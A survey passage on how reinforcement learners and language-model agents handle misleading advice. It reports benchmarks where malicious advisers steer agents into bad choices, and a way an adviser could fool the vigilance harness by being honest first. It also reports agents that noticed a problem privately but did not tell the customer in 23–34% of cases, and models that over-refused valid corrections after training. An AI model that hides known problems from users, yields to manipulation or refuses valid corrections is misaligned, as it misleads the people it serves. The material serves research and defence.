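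The safety margin was also a problem. The version the theorem applies to was 2.14, larger than any possible benefit, so the learner never asked for advice. The version used instead should have covered the error in 90% of cases, but it did so in only 47% of the cases where advice looked useful. Fitting those cases separately raised coverage to 85%.

One test of the certificate replaced half of the adviser's valid answers with plausible wrong actions. Without the certificate, the learner followed all of them. With it, the learner followed about 47% of the wrong answers and 65% of the correct ones. But reward was higher without the certificate, by 0.022 on one task and 0.026 on the other, because the learner lost more reward by rejecting a third of the correct advice than it gained by rejecting wrong advice.

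They also simulated an adviser that repeats its errors, which is the fault that matters most with language models. About 88% of its advice was wrong. The certificate cut the share of advice the learner followed from 100% to 27%, but most of the advice it accepted was still wrong, and it rejected 65% of the correct advice. Average reward was 0.368 with the certificate and 0.361 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

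### Learning from a flawed program

A language model can also write the whole policy as a program once before training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 do this for a set of grid tasks. They ran each program, watched for failures and asked for corrections, which took about six rounds for the hardest task. Some programs given only the learner's limited view still made it move in circles or alternate between the same few actions.

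Their method, *value warmstart*, copies only the program's judgement of states. They train a network to imitate the program, run it, and record how much reward usually follows from each state. The learner then starts with that number as the Q-value of *every* action in the state. The more obvious approach, training the learner's Q-values on the program's actions, copies the program's mistakes along with its skills.

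This is close to potential-based shaping, which also shifts all the actions in a state by the same amount. The learner starts out valuing holding the key above not holding it, but has no preference among actions to unlearn. The program still gives it suggestions on up to a quarter of its steps at first, falling to 2.5%.

They tested this on a task with eight parts, from finding a key to picking up a box in the next room, and replaced one or two parts of a working program with random actions. A learner without help stayed near zero reward. When door-opening was random, the program alone earned about 0.88, and the learner reached about 0.9 within half a million steps. When the search for the box was random, the program earned only about 0.2, but the learner reached a similar level to the others by the end of training. With the worst pair of faults, in finding the door and finding the box, the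 learner reached about 0.6.

Learners that copied the actions of the same damaged programs performed well at first, but their performance fell to almost zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. When the programs had one faulty part, the learners had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7 after 2 million steps.

However, random actions are a relatively harmless kind of error, because a program that acts at random near a door will eventually open it, while one that walks in circles never will. In a separate test, Kadkol and Wong hand-wrote a program that always made the mistakes they had seen in the model's attempts, such as trying the door before fetching the key. A learner that copied its actions levelled off at a reward of about 0.1 on the same task. They did not try value warmstart on that program.

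## Language-model agents that receive misleading advice

A language model can also take advice. A *language-model agent* carries out a task by writing text, choosing among options or calling tools, and it receives advice as text in its prompt. For example, a user might guess where a bug is, or another model might recommend a link to click.

Most of the learners in earlier sections keep advice and experience separate, so a designer can set how much the advice counts. A language model reads the advice together with the task, so the advice is already part of the reasoning the model uses to judge it. The agent also usually gets no reward until the task is over, and its weights don't change while it works, so nothing corrects its mistakes along the way unless it checks for itself.

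In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible wrong suggestion, such as a confident guess at which file contains a bug, to each task in six existing benchmarks without changing the right answer. Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate dropped from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's dropped from 67.9% to 61.7%.

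On bug-fixing tasks, some agents treated the user's wrong guess as their own hypothesis in their reasoning. On customer-service tasks, three Gemini models noticed the problem in their private reasoning in about 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those they never told the customer.

An agent that can test its work can use the results in place of reward. When Wu and colleagues told agents to always follow the wrong suggestion, the agents still fixed 50% to 61% of the bugs, because they could run tests and correct themselves.

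A general warning about misleading suggestions recovered part of the loss on most benchmarks. But every added suggestion was wrong, so the scores don't show whether the warned agents could still use good advice.

### Helpful and malicious advisers

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used both kinds. In the first version of the study, from February 2026, a language model played ten puzzles of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model was allowed twice as many moves as the shortest solution needed.

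A second model advised the player in plain language. A planning program supplied it with the solution, so its advice didn't depend on its own skill at the puzzle. As a helpful adviser, it guided the player along the solution, and as a malicious one, it argued for plans that wasted moves or jammed a box. In another condition, the experimenters also warned the player that the adviser might be trying to mislead it.

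The five models were GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. Playing alone, GPT-5 solved every puzzle, Grok 4 Fast solved 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28%. Models that were good at the puzzles could still lack *vigilance*, the ability to follow good advice and ignore bad, and be misled by a malicious adviser even after the warning. The models wrote longer reasoning when the advice was malicious, but often followed it anyway and failed.

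The vigilance score adds a point when the player ignores bad advice or benefits from good advice, and subtracts a point when it does the opposite. It leaves out cases where the player alone would have got the result the adviser wanted. Robinson and colleagues designed it so that ignoring everyone earns no credit, but this works only for players that solve about half the puzzles alone. A player that ignores all advice and solves a share p of the puzzles alone scores 2p − 1, which is 0 at p = 0.5 but 0.96 at Grok 4 Fast's 98%. The score therefore favors strong players, so it is more striking that strength and vigilance still did not always go together.

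In a later revision, Robinson and colleagues moved to three tasks closer to real work. The agent had to find a safe download of a game demo among links that could lead to viruses, pick the best of four second-hand listings, or choose which of four proposed code changes was safe to merge. GPT-5 was given the right choice and wrote one or two sentences of advice per decision. The table shows average success rates for six newer models.

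| Task | Alone | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Online shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| All | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Guessing among four listings would be right 25% of the time, so the malicious adviser made the shoppers slightly worse than chance.

All six models scored between 67% and 74% without advice, a range too narrow to show whether more capable models resist misleading advice better. They still differed in vigilance. With malicious advice, GPT-5.6 Terra's score fell to 23.3% and Gemini 3.6 Flash's to 46.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 30.0%, about average, but it gained only 3 points from helpful advice.

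The models could tell good advice from bad. Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the outcome of each advised action from −1 to 1 without showing them the adviser's argument. The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the models trust advisers naively and suggest that training on human approval may have taught them to.

### The vigilance harness

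Their remedy is a *vigilance harness*, a program that keeps the adviser's argument away from the model that decides. It queries the model three times per decision, in separate contexts:

1. One query reads the advice and reduces it to an action, such as "merge change B".
2. An evaluator sees that action, without the argument for it, and rates its outcome v between −1 and 1.
3. A third query, which sees neither the advice nor the rating, chooses the action the agent would take on its own.

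The harness keeps a running estimate λ of the adviser's good intent, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of seeing such advice from a helpful adviser and (1 − v)/2 as the probability of seeing it from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is helpful:

P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

The estimate moves only part of the way towards P, and less for ratings near zero:

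new λ = λ + 0.5 · |v| · (P − λ)

Robinson and colleagues represent the agent's own ability with a fixed number τ, the model's success rate when it does the task alone. Each action scores τ if the agent chose it independently, plus λ if the adviser recommended it, and the harness takes the action with the higher score. When the agent and the adviser choose different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ.

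Suppose τ is 0.7 and the adviser keeps making suggestions that the evaluator rates +0.6. After the first suggestion, P is 0.8 and λ rises to 0.59. Then λ reaches 0.67 after the second and 0.73 after the third, so the agent rejects two good suggestions before it follows one.

| Protection | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
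| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness raised agents' scores by 36 points under malicious advice, twice as much as a prompt telling the agent that the advice might be manipulative. Under helpful advice, it lowered scores by 17 points, which removed most of the 20 points that unprotected agents had gained from that advice.

An agent that ignored every adviser would score 71.2% in both columns. By these averages, ignoring advice beats the harness if fewer than 61% of advisers are helpful, and following advice without protection beats it if more than 68% are. Between those figures the harness scores highest, but by less than half a percentage point.

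The results differ by task, though, because the ratings of good advice differ. A first suggestion with a positive rating v raises λ to 0.5 + v²/4. Good code changes were rated +0.92 on average, which gives a λ of 0.71, just above that task's average τ of 0.67. On that task, the harness scored 83.3% with a helpful adviser, 63.3% with a malicious one and 66.7% with none, so it gained more from the helpful adviser than it lost to the malicious one. Good links in the web task were rated only +0.05 on average, which leaves λ at about 0.5, and the agents got no benefit from the helpful adviser.

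The value of τ also matters. With τ at 0.2, agents given malicious advice succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Even the worst possible rating lowers λ only from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above 0.2, so these agents follow the first piece of advice however bad it is.

An adviser could also exploit the running estimate by being honest at first. Three suggestions rated +0.9 raise λ to 0.90. If the fourth is a trap and the evaluator rates it −0.8, λ falls only to 0.74, so an agent with τ at 0.7 still follows it despite the negative rating. Robinson and colleagues did not test this, since their advisers were either helpful throughout or malicious throughout.

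The harness needs no reward from the environment, but it depends on the evaluator. In Sokoban, where the models rated bad moves less accurately, the harness protected them less well than the simple warning did.

### Yielding to right and wrong users

A prompt that seems to make an agent more sceptical may only make it more stubborn. To tell the two apart, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models both when they were right and when they were wrong. After a model answered a question, a simulated user pushed for a different answer, using the same words in both cases.

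They summarise the result with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct users the model yields to, F is the share of incorrect users it yields to, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that yields to 80% of correct users and 20% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.68. A model that yields to both groups equally often, or never yields, has a d′ of 0.

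The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. The Ministral and DeepSeek models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in almost every time, whether or not the user was right.

Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to treat a user's word as a reason to re-check, and to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived the check. When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of yielding to wrong ones fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting right ones fell from 99% to 38%. If half the users are right, its overall error rate falls from 49% to about 37%, even though it now rejects most valid corrections. GPT-6 Luna became less willing to accept any correction, right or wrong, and its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, did not improve.

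Asking models to reason step by step has mixed effects. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that it can make them keep a wrong first answer even when all their peers give the right one.

Models did much better when they had something reliable to check. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same models act as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Customers could plead or claim authority, but they couldn't write the system message. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests.

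### Training to resist and accept persuasion

Training can cause the same overcorrection as prompting. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three small models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users. When a user offered the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong, these models accepted it only 27% to 47% of the time. Models trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer, accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections. They also resisted mistaken users much better than the models trained to disagree.

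Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, trained models only on bad advice. They paired each problem with a misleading plan and a correct solution, and trained the model to produce the solution despite the plan. A model that ignores all plans would fit this data as well as one that ignores only bad plans. They then used reinforcement learning, still with bad plans, and rewarded only correct answers. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 30 competition mathematics problems.

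| Training | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions despite bad plans | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

The first stage made the model nearly immune to bad plans but also unable to benefit from good ones. Reinforcement learning restored the benefit but removed half of the protection. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so these changes amount to three to six problems. On a shopping task with a different model, the first stage raised the score with bad plans from 15.4% to 30.2% and lowered the score with good plans by only 2 points.

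*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains models on both correct and misleading advice. Two small models debated trivia questions, and a program branched each debate into alternative replies and scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to. Training favoured the higher-scoring replies. *Persuasion-balanced training* uses equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should accept. In the table, the first figure is how often the model was right when it should have resisted, and the second is how often it was right when it should have accepted.

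| Model | Untrained | Trained only to resist | Balanced training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 25% / 66% | 65% / 22% | 53% / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% / 59% | 55% / 19% | 62% / 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% / 62% | 51% / 14% | 80% / 69% |

Training only to resist made the largest model worse at both, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions. Balanced training improved both figures for the two Llama models.

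Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia because a model often recognises a correct answer that it failed to produce, but it gives the model no reason to accept a correct answer to which it gives a low probability.

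## Good advice the learner cannot yet check

The language models with balanced training accepted a proposed answer when they already gave it a high probability. Most other defences against bad advice have the same limitation, because the learner compares the advice with its Q-values, its record of past episodes or its own policy, and discounts whatever doesn't fit. Following advice that its estimates already favour changes little, and the learner rejects the advice that would teach it most because that advice goes against its estimates.

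The problem is worst at the start, when the learner's estimates hold almost no information. In an extreme case, the certified gate for language-model advice rejected most unverified advice.

### Ten moves before the first reward

Suppose a learner must make ten correct moves in a row to earn a reward of 1, with four choices each time, and any wrong move ends the episode with no reward. A learner that moves at random succeeds in about one episode in a million (1 in 4¹⁰). A learner that follows a perfect adviser succeeds in its first episode.

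Researchers call this kind of task a *combination lock*, and the idea goes back at least to a 1993 paper by Koenig and Simmons. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses a similar lock to show why Q-learning with random exploration struggles. If the Q-values start at zero, a failed episode earns no reward and leaves them at zero, so the learner learns no more from failing on the ninth move than on the first.

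The first success raises only the Q-value of the tenth move, so the learner still has to get the first nine right by chance, which takes another 262,000 episodes on average. Then it has to get the first eight right, and so on, bringing the total to about 1.4 million episodes. With twenty moves, the first success alone would take about a trillion episodes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that ε-greedy exploration is merely inefficient when each decision stands alone, but in a lock its regret grows exponentially with the number of moves.

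Partial trust helps less than one might expect. If the learner follows each tip half the time and otherwise moves at random, it makes the right move with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The probability that it makes ten right moves in a row, as it must, is 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.9%.

| Chance of following each tip | Success per episode | Average episodes to first success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
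| 0.25 | 0.03% | 3,892 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 110 |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 45.9% | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

A learner that follows a perfect adviser 90% of the time loses more than half the value of the advice in each episode. In a twenty-move task, a learner that follows half the tips succeeds only once in 12,000 episodes, though that is still thousands of times better than ignoring the advice. It also gets little useful evidence about the adviser, because nearly all its episodes fail even though every tip was right.

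Opening the lock takes a million episodes by random search, but far fewer by systematic exploration. R-MAX, which heads for actions it hasn't tried, would open it after at most 30 failed episodes, because there are only 30 wrong moves. But it has to recognise each position when it returns to it. In large tasks, methods that explore this way need to estimate how uncertain the learner is about each action, which is hard to do with a neural network that works from camera images.

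### Advice that works only if the learner keeps following it

In the lock, a single tip followed in isolation is merely useless, but in other tasks it can do harm. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) studies teachers who can give only a limited number of tips. Such a teacher usually recommends the action with the highest Q-value in its own table. That Q-value is the total future reward for a learner that keeps acting as the teacher would, but the learner usually returns to its own policy after the tip.

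Suppose a learner in a maze can enter a tunnel, which earns 100 if it makes the next five moves correctly and loses 50 otherwise, or take an open path, which always earns 20. The teacher can get through the tunnel, so it recommends the tunnel. A learner that enters and then picks among four moves at random gets through about once in a thousand times, so following the advice earns it about −50 on average. If the learner rates the teacher by results, it will lower the teacher's rating even though the teacher made no mistake.

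Fachantidis and colleagues give the example of a person playing Pac-Man, who often plays for short-term survival. A far-sighted program may recommend a move that helps only much later, and only if the player keeps following its plan. The researchers argue that a teacher in this position should recommend actions that are good on average, whatever the learner does next. In the maze, that means recommending the open path. This avoids the harm of following only part of a plan, but a learner known to follow only some of its advice gets less ambitious advice.

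### Trying the advice for whole episodes

The learner can avoid both problems by deciding once per episode whether to follow the advice. A learner that tosses a coin before each episode of the lock, then follows either all the tips or none, succeeds half the time. A learner that tosses a coin before each move accepts the same share of the advice but succeeds 0.9% of the time.

This suggests a simple procedure in which the learner follows the advice for a few complete episodes, compares the total reward with what it earns by itself, and keeps whichever does better. The Mario learner similarly followed each tip for a set number of tries, but a trial of the whole policy also tests tips that work only in combination.

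One trial is often not enough to judge an adviser. If the adviser is right on 90% of moves and its errors are random, following all its advice opens the lock in 35% of episodes. A learner that rejects an adviser after one failure would reject this one 65% of the time, but a learner that waits for five failures in a row would reject it only 12% of the time.

Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their learner receives several complete policies from advisers and doesn't know which is best. For each policy, it tracks the average reward and adds a margin that shrinks as it gathers more data on that policy. It runs the policy with the highest sum until it has doubled that policy's running time, then compares them all again. A policy the learner has rarely tried has a wide margin,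 so the learner will try it again even if its first results were poor. If a policy's rewards fall too far below its earlier average, the learner stops early and drops it for a while.

The learner's regret, compared with always using the best of the m policies, grows roughly as √(mT) over T steps. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula because the learner judges each policy as a whole, without working out the value of individual actions. In a simulated grid with four policies, one optimal, the regret per step stayed about the same as the grid grew, while a standard learner without advice did worse. But the guarantee is only relative to the advice. If all the policies are bad, the learner settles on the least bad one and never develops its own.

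The learner also can't tell from a whole-episode trial which tip was wrong. If the adviser always gives the same wrong tip for the seventh move of the lock, every trial fails, and the learner rejects the nine good tips along with the bad one.

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial solution. An existing policy, called the guide, controls the first part of each episode, and then the learner takes over, at first for only the last few moves. Once the two together score well enough, the learner takes over earlier. With a perfect guide, the learner would find the tenth move of the lock in four tries on average, then the ninth in another four, and the whole sequence in about 40 episodes.

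With the wrong seventh tip, the learner would never get past the first stage, because the guide never gets it to the tenth move. But Uchendu and colleagues also tried picking the handover point at random in each episode. If the guide can make anywhere from zero to nine of the moves, this version opens the lock after about 1,900 episodes on average. Most of its successes come from episodes where the guide makes six moves and the learner guesses the remaining four.

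A learner with a guide can provably learn from a number of samples that grows polynomially with the length of the task, while ε-greedy exploration alone needs exponentially many. The guide may choose bad actions, as long as it reaches all the states that the best policy visits reasonably often. In the lock, a guide with random errors on 10% of moves meets this condition, since it reaches the tenth position 39% of the time. A guide that is always wrong on the seventh move never reaches the last three positions, so the proof doesn't cover it.

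In the experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up objects from camera images. With only 20 demonstrations, a policy that imitated them succeeded 19% of the time, and a standard learner with the demonstrations in its memory never succeeded. The learner with a guide succeeded 91% of the time. The method helped little when the guide was too weak to get near the goal. In the largest simulated mazes, with the two smallest sets of training data, scores were close to zero with and without the guide. On one task, opening a door with a robot hand, adding the guide lowered the average score from 50.2 to 28.5 when training data was plentiful, although the results with the guide varied widely.

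The guide can also be hostile. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide trained to stand still in a small maze. This guide would hold the learner back until the end of the handover and make learning slower than it would be with random exploration.

### What a trial costs

A trial is worthwhile if the likely gain exceeds the likely loss. Let p be the chance that the advice is good, G the reward it would add per episode, and N the number of remaining episodes in which the learner would otherwise do worse. Let k be the number of trial episodes and c the reward lost in each one if the advice is bad. The trial pays on average when

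p × G × N > (1 − p) × k × c

At the start of the lock, c is almost zero, because a learner that never earns any reward gives up nothing by trying the advice. The trial is worthwhile even if the learner thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that the advice is good. So a learner should be most willing to try unverified advice when it knows least, but a learner that judges advice by its own estimates is least willing then.

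The cost rises as the learner improves. Suppose it already earns 10 per episode, good advice would raise this to 12, and bad advice would reduce it to nothing. With five trial episodes, the minimum chance that makes a trial worthwhile depends on how many episodes remain:

| Remaining episodes | Minimum chance that the advice is good |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |

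Noisy rewards make trials longer. If the learner's reward varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10, it needs about 100 episodes to reduce the standard error of the average to 1, which is half the gain it is trying to detect. With 100 trial episodes and 1,000 remaining, the minimum chance that the advice is good for a trial to be worthwhile rises from 2.4% to 33%.

This overstates the loss from very bad advice, because the learner can stop early. If the advice loses 10 per episode, four episodes are usually enough to detect it. Advice that is only slightly worse takes much longer to detect but loses less per episode. In Azar and colleagues' analysis, the time the learner spends on an inferior policy grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in average reward from the best policy. A policy with a tenth of the gap therefore takes a hundred times as long to rule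 out and loses ten times as much reward in total.

N is smaller when the task changes. If the goal moves every ten episodes, as in one of Mesto and Cruz's experiments, a five-episode trial uses up half the time in which its result is useful. The learner also has to repeat its trials, because advice that failed before a change may be right after it. Azar and colleagues' algorithm reconsiders every policy from time to time, but each round lasts about as long as all earlier rounds together, so a learner that has run for a million steps could take another million to reconsider a policy it has dropped.

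### Harm that the learner cannot undo

The calculation assumes that the learner starts fresh after a bad trial. If a trial can destroy the robot, the loss continues for all the remaining episodes. The right-hand side then becomes (1 − p) × N × c, N cancels, and the trial is worthwhile only if p / (1 − p) > c / G. With the same numbers, the advice must have an 83% chance of being good, however much time the learner has left.

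Most guarantees for learners exclude this case by assumption. Azar and colleagues assume that the best policy earns the same long-run average from every state, so the learner can always recover from a bad trial by switching to it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

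Without such an assumption, no learner can succeed by trial and error alone. Suppose there are two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't find out which is which without trying one, and if it tries the wrong one it can't go back. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They let the learner ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current state. The learner can then avoid a dangerous action without having tried it.

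The 2024 paper proves that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

With a million sections and 100,000 questions, for example, the learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. In this construction, a single wrong action has, on average, about a one in four million chance of causing a catastrophe. But over 100 million steps the learner makes about 45 million mistakes, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about one in 80,000.

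The learner can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and *local generalization* holds, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and finds the most similar past state in which the mentor recommended that action. If the two states are close enough, the learner acts on its prediction. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Learning the pattern limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar states limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the time available grows, both the total risk beyond the mentor's own and the share of steps on which the learner asks shrink towards zero.

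The share of steps on which the learner asks for help can shrink very slowly. In the 2025 paper's version, the limit on the number of questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of measurements that describe a state. Leaving out constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 3% of steps for n = 1, 10% for n = 2 and 53% for a robot with ten sensors (n = 10).

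The 2025 paper also shows that an algorithm with this kind of safety guarantee earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when the learner never starts over. But if the mentor is mediocre, the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as that mentor.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies a learner that sometimes lets an adviser decide for it. Plaut and colleagues explain that this learner can become better than its adviser, as long as the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and possible environments.

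Under Kosoy's condition, the learner has to trust the adviser about which actions are safe, because it can't test that for itself, but it can learn from reward which of the safe actions is best. So these results don't protect a learner from an adviser who is wrong about safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the system.

### Predicted Q-values

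When mistakes are recoverable, a learner can have a guarantee for both good and bad advice. Golowich and Moitra prove this for tasks with many steps, where the adviser predicts the Q-value of every action in every state. The goal is *sublinear* regret, measured here against the optimal policy over all the episodes. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

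Good advice has to meet a condition called *distillation*. In every state, the prediction for the best action must be at least as high as its true value. Predictions for other actions can be too high or too low. A looser version requires only that some nearly optimal action has a prediction that isn't much too low.

The condition matters because underrating the best action does more harm than overrating a bad one. In a single-state example, one of A actions pays 1 and the rest pay 1 − Δ. If the adviser predicts 1 − Δ for every action, its only error is on the best one. No learner can then do better than it would without advice, and regret is of order A/Δ. If the only error is instead on an inferior action, the paper's algorithm has regret of about 1/Δ, which is roughly a tenth as much when there are ten actions.

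When predictions are good, regret depends on the size of the *fooling set* F, the state-action pairs whose predictions are misleadingly high. These are mainly inferior actions that look at least as good as the best one. The second column below gives the regret limits for S states, A actions and T steps, leaving out logarithms and factors for the length of an episode. The third column compares them with the limit for a learner without advice, assuming 10,000 state-action pairs, 100 of them in the fooling set, and λ = 0.01.

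| Predictions | Limit on regret | Compared with no advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | √(SAT) | 1 |
| Distillation | √(size of F × T) + √(λSAT) | 0.2 |
| Arbitrary | √(SAT / λ) | 10 |

λ has the same role as in the single-state version, but the multi-step version is harder because an error about one state spreads to the states before it, so the algorithm needs a more careful way of combining the predictions with experience.

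The learner keeps a lower and an upper limit on the Q-value of each action in each state, based on its own experience. When it first reaches a state, it ignores the predicted Q-values and tries the action with the widest gap between these limits. Once the uncertainty in that state is small enough, it switches to the action with the highest prediction. It never picks an action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit, and it lowers a prediction when experience shows it is too high.

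The learner switches from exploring to following the predictions separately in each state, based on what it knows about that state. The advice about a state therefore stays available however late the learner reaches it, which is not the case with a fading schedule. Instead of setting λ, a designer can specify the largest regret they would accept, and the algorithm then follows the predictions as closely as that limit allows.

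The limits leave out large factors. In the full version of the worst-case limit, the factor for the episode length H is H⁵, while the best limits for learners without advice have a factor of about H. For the ten-move lock, that is 100,000 instead of 10. Regret can never exceed the number of steps, so with λ = 0.01 the worst-case limit would rule nothing out for the lock until the learner had taken trillions of steps. Random search would open the lock long before that. Golowich and Moitra did not try to make this factor small. Their results show that a learner can use good predictions and still recover from arbitrary ones, but the limits are too loose to predict how long it would take.

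### Consistency and robustness

Golowich and Moitra's two guarantees illustrate a trade-off from research on *algorithms with predictions*, which studies how to use a forecast that may be wrong. This research usually measures an algorithm by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. *Consistency* is the worst ratio when the prediction is right, and *robustness* is the worst ratio whatever the prediction. Both are best when close to 1. This consistency is unrelated to the consistency C of an adviser.

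The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. Renting for 99 days and buying on the hundredth never costs more than 1.99 times the minimum. A skier who follows a forecast instead pays the minimum when the forecast is right, which is a consistency of 1. But there is no limit on how much a wrong forecast can cost, because a skier who expects a short season keeps renting however long it lasts.

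A compromise is to buy on day 50 if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and on day 200 if it is for fewer. This gives a consistency of 1.49 and a robustness of 2.99. The skier's guarantee is better than 1.99 when the forecast is right but worse when it is wrong.

Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, argue that these measures are too coarse because each takes the worst case over all possible forecasts. Suppose the forecast is ten days. A skier who plans to buy on day 200 and one who plans to buy on day 100 both pay the minimum if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the first may pay 2.99 times the minimum and the second only 1.99 times. In this case, the compromise weakens protection against a wrong forecast without lowering the cost when the forecast is right. They design rules that make the best possible trade-off for each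 forecast separately.

A learner could apply the same reasoning to action advice. A wrong tip may waste one step or end the episode, depending on the action, so the learner doesn't have to trust every tip equally.

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies a decision-maker that gets a single run through a changing environment. It must weigh a trusted policy with a known worst-case cost ratio against untrusted advice that may be much better or much worse. The paper's algorithm, PROP, takes the action closest to the advice among those within a set distance of the trusted policy's action.

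If the adviser only suggests actions, PROP always moves a fixed fraction λ of the way from the trusted action to the advised one. If the trusted policy would set a heater to 20 degrees and the adviser suggests 30, λ = 0.5 gives 25. Raising λ improves consistency but worsens robustness, and the researchers prove that no choice of λ avoids this tradeoff. The proof covers only this fixed-fraction rule, so another way of using suggestions might do better.

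If the adviser also predicts future costs, PROP can adjust its trust after each step. It adds that step's cost to the adviser's new prediction of the remaining cost, then subtracts the old prediction. If the adviser predicted a remaining cost of 100, the step cost 15, and the new prediction is 95, the old one was 10 too low. PROP adds up these errors and stays closer to the trusted policy as the total grows. With this rule, the consistency is 1, and the robustness approaches that of the trusted policy over a long run.

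This works because the learner can start checking a prediction of future cost after one step, whereas a bare suggestion contains no prediction to check. While PROP follows the advice, the errors add up to the cost so far plus the latest prediction, minus the first prediction. Taken literally, the formula therefore lets an adviser who starts with a very high prediction give high-cost advice for a long time before the total becomes positive. A designer could prevent this by capping the first prediction at the trusted policy's expected cost.

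The guarantee also depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that, under the trusted policy, the effect of starting from a different state dies out over time. This assumption fails when a mistake has lasting effects, as when a robot falls down a staircase and can't recover.

Even a prediction that seems honest can take a full episode to test. In the ten-move lock, an adviser might predict at every step that the final reward will be 1. Unless a wrong move visibly ends the episode, the adviser passes this check on each of the first nine moves, whether or not the tips are right. If they are wrong, the learner finds out only when the tenth move earns nothing.
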